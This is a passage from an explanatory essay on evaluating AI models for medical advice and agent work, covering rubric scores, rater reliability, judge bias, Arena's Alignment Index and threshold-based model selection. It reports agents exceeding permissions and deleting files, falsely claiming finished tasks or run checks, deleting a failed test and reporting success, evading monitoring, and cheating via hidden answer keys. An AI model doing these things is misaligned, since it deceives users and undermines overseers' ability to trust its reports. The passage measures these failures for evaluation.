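| Score | out of 25 | 40% | 24% |

A patient who didn't know about the danger would probably vote for Reply 2, but under these criteria it loses to a reply that contains little besides the warning. Unlike a vote, the criteria also show why it lost.

An average over many questions can still hide a reply like this one. If a model scores 24 percent on this question and 90 percent on nine others, its average is 83 percent, and readers can't tell from that figure that the model recommended a dangerous drug. A separate count of the replies that meet a seriously negative criterion would show it, and could be calculated from the same data.

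NOHARM, the test built on specialists' ratings of possible actions in real cases, mainly measures the share of cases in which a system's advice could have led to severe harm. Researchers can test a new system against the same ratings without gathering the specialists again.

NOHARM also counts omissions, so it is stricter than Arena's fact check on a model that avoids committing itself. If a patient needs an urgent scan and the model recommends nothing, the model makes no false claim, but NOHARM counts the missing scan as harm. But experts must work out in advance which actions matter in every case. The cases are also questions from one doctor to another, so a good result doesn't show how well a model advises a patient who leaves out relevant facts.

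### How reliable the ratings are

Ratings depend on who gives them. On MOOVE, clinicians agreed moderately about harmlessness and less about accuracy. In the eye-care study, agreement was much better on accuracy than on harm. Agreement seems to depend on the questions and on how the organisers define each criterion, so a new project would have to measure agreement among its own raters.

Disagreement matters most when failures are rare. Suppose raters catch 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 4 percent of acceptable ones. A model that gives harmful answers 2 percent of the time will then appear to fail 5.5 percent of the time, and most of its apparent failures will be false alarms. A model that gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time will appear to fail 11.6 percent of the time, only about twice as often as the first model, although it actually fails five times as often.

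Having two raters judge every answer, and counting only the failures they both report, reduces false alarms. If the raters err independently, the two models' apparent failure rates become 1.4 and 6.5 percent. But this method also misses more than a third of the harmful answers. Sending disputed answers to a third rater would recover some of them but cost more.

Measuring a failure rate precisely requires people to rate many answers. If 6 of a model's 200 answers fail, its observed failure rate is 3 percent, but the 95 percent interval extends to about 6.4 percent. With 15 failures in 500 answers, the upper end falls to 4.9 percent, so it takes about 500 rated answers to show that a model with a 3 percent failure rate is below 5 percent. Showing this separately for each of MOOVE's 76 specialties would take 38,000 rated answers for each model, or 1,900 hours of clinicians' time at three minutes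 an answer.

This is why HealthBench uses a model judge, but model judges have their own biases. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges picked their own answers 70 percent more often than people picked those answers. HealthBench's original judge was an OpenAI model, and it graded OpenAI's models among others. The bias may be smaller when a judge only decides whether a reply mentions bleeding, because that leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better of two replies. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the judge came from another company and doctors rechecked a random sample of its decisions.

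Harmlessness is a particularly risky criterion to hand over, as the developers of the model judge for MOOVE's prompts found.

### Recording what agents do

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example to search the web, edit files or run commands. Its actions leave a record, so evaluators can identify some failures without relying on anyone's opinion of the final answer.

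In October 2026 Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work. According to Arena's guide to Agent Mode, it measures three kinds of failure:

- unauthorised action, when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted
- false attribution, when it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts
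- deceptive completion, when it claims to have finished a task that it hasn't finished

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300, which is enough to measure a 2 percent failure rate to within about half a percentage point.

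Arena publishes the Alignment Index separately from the Agent Arena Index, which ranks how well agents work. The Agent Arena Index is an equally weighted average of four signals: whether users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise the agent more than they complain, whether its corrections satisfy them, and how quickly it recovers from its own faulty commands. The first three depend on the user's reaction, so an agent that falsely but convincingly claims to have finished a task can earn confirmation and praise. That would raise its Agent Arena ranking, while the same false claim would count against it in the Alignment Index. If the two were combined into a single score, the praise could hide the deception.

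In its account of its agent methodology, Arena calls this behaviour "bluffing" and describes it as rarer than leaving part of a job undone. Arena also explains how the performance ranking avoids a problem that affected MOOVE. The site picks the model for each session at random, so no model should get more than its share of hard tasks.

The performance scores are still relative, since each one is the difference from an average model. Suppose three models complete 90, 80 and 70 percent of their tasks. The best scores +10. Adding a fourth model that completes 96 percent raises the average to 84 and lowers the former leader's score to +6, although that model's failure rate is still 10 percent.

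Independent figures suggest that serious deception by agents is uncommon but not negligible. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. If such cases occur independently at that rate, someone who starts 50 sessions has a 64 percent chance of at least one. Severe attempts to evade monitoring also occurred in about 2 percent of sessions.

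The order of the models depends on which misbehaviour the researchers count. CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, such as using a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Grok. Claude Opus 5.5 does well on both CheatBench and Arena's index, but Grok has the highest cheating rate of these four despite ranking near the top of Arena's index.

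The two results may concern different versions of Grok, since IT Brew doesn't say which one CheatBench tested. Both could also be true of the same version, because an agent may respect a user's files during ordinary work and still copy an answer when it finds one. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's researchers, told IT Brew that instructing an agent to do its own work, for example, can sometimes limit cheating, so the cheating rate also depends on how people set up the agent.

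Records of this kind are less useful for professional advice. In one week of Agent Mode, the most common kinds of task were writing code, looking things up, planning, and working with images or video. A session's record can show that an agent deleted a file, but it usually can't show harm that appears later, such as bleeding that starts a week after a patient follows the agent's advice.

### Three models, three winners

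A hospital that has both preference scores and failure rates must still decide how to use them. Suppose it is choosing between three models, K, L and M, to answer patients' questions. Doctors have voted on the models' answers and rated 500 answers from each model for harmlessness, using the same questions for all three. The last column shows the preference score minus 5 points for each percentage point of the failure rate.

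| Model | Preference score | Failure rate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1520 | 12% | 1460 |
| L | 1500 | 6% | 1470 |
| M | 1470 | 3% | 1455 |

K ranks first on preference alone and L on the weighted sum. If the hospital considers only models with a failure rate below 5 percent and chooses the most preferred of those, it chooses M, the only one that qualifies.

The weighted sum requires choosing how many points to subtract for each percentage point of failure, and the winner depends on that choice. K wins if the deduction is less than about 3.3 points, L wins if it is between 3.3 and 10, and M wins if it is above 10. Greater popularity can also offset harm. If K became 11 points more popular, it would overtake L on the weighted sum while still giving a harmful answer to 12 percent of questions.

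A threshold prevents that, because a model that fails it is excluded however many votes it wins. Preference votes can still rank the models that pass, and they penalise a model that stays below the limit by refusing to answer or by filling every reply with warnings. The hospital gives up less than the scores might suggest, since M would still win about 43 percent of votes against K. Over 10,000 questions, M would give about 300 harmful answers and K about 1,200.

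But the winner depends on the threshold, as it did on the price. At 7 percent L wins, at 15 percent K wins, and at 2 percent the hospital has no model to choose. The same happens with real figures, the harmlessness failure rates that Elhassan and colleagues published for 12 models.

| Failure rate must be below | Models that qualify | Most preferred of these |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | – |
| 7% | 2 | DeepSeek-Chat |
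| 10% | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 20% | 12 | GPT-OSS 120B |

These models weren't all tested on the same cases, so a clinic can't use the table to choose between them. DeepSeek-Chat, at 5.0 percent, misses the strictest limit by a margin too small to measure. A hospital could make such cut-offs less rigid by asking for more ratings on models close to the limit.

A limit on failures is easier to defend if it is set by comparison with what people would otherwise rely on. Three doctors checked the Hannover drug information centre's replies, and each found factual errors in more than 5 percent of them. A 5 percent limit would therefore have excluded a service that the doctors almost always preferred to ChatGPT. Where patients would otherwise get no advice at all, a hospital might reasonably accept a higher failure rate from a model than it would if the model were replacing its own pharmacists.

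The limit should also depend on how bad the failures are. MOOVE's failure rate counts an answer that could mislead (−1) the same as a dangerous one (−2), so a single limit may be too strict for misleading answers and far too lenient for dangerous ones. A hospital could allow 5 percent of answers to be misleading but only 0.5 percent to be dangerous. Checking the lower limit would take at least 600 rated answers from each model even if none were dangerous, and several times as many if a few were.
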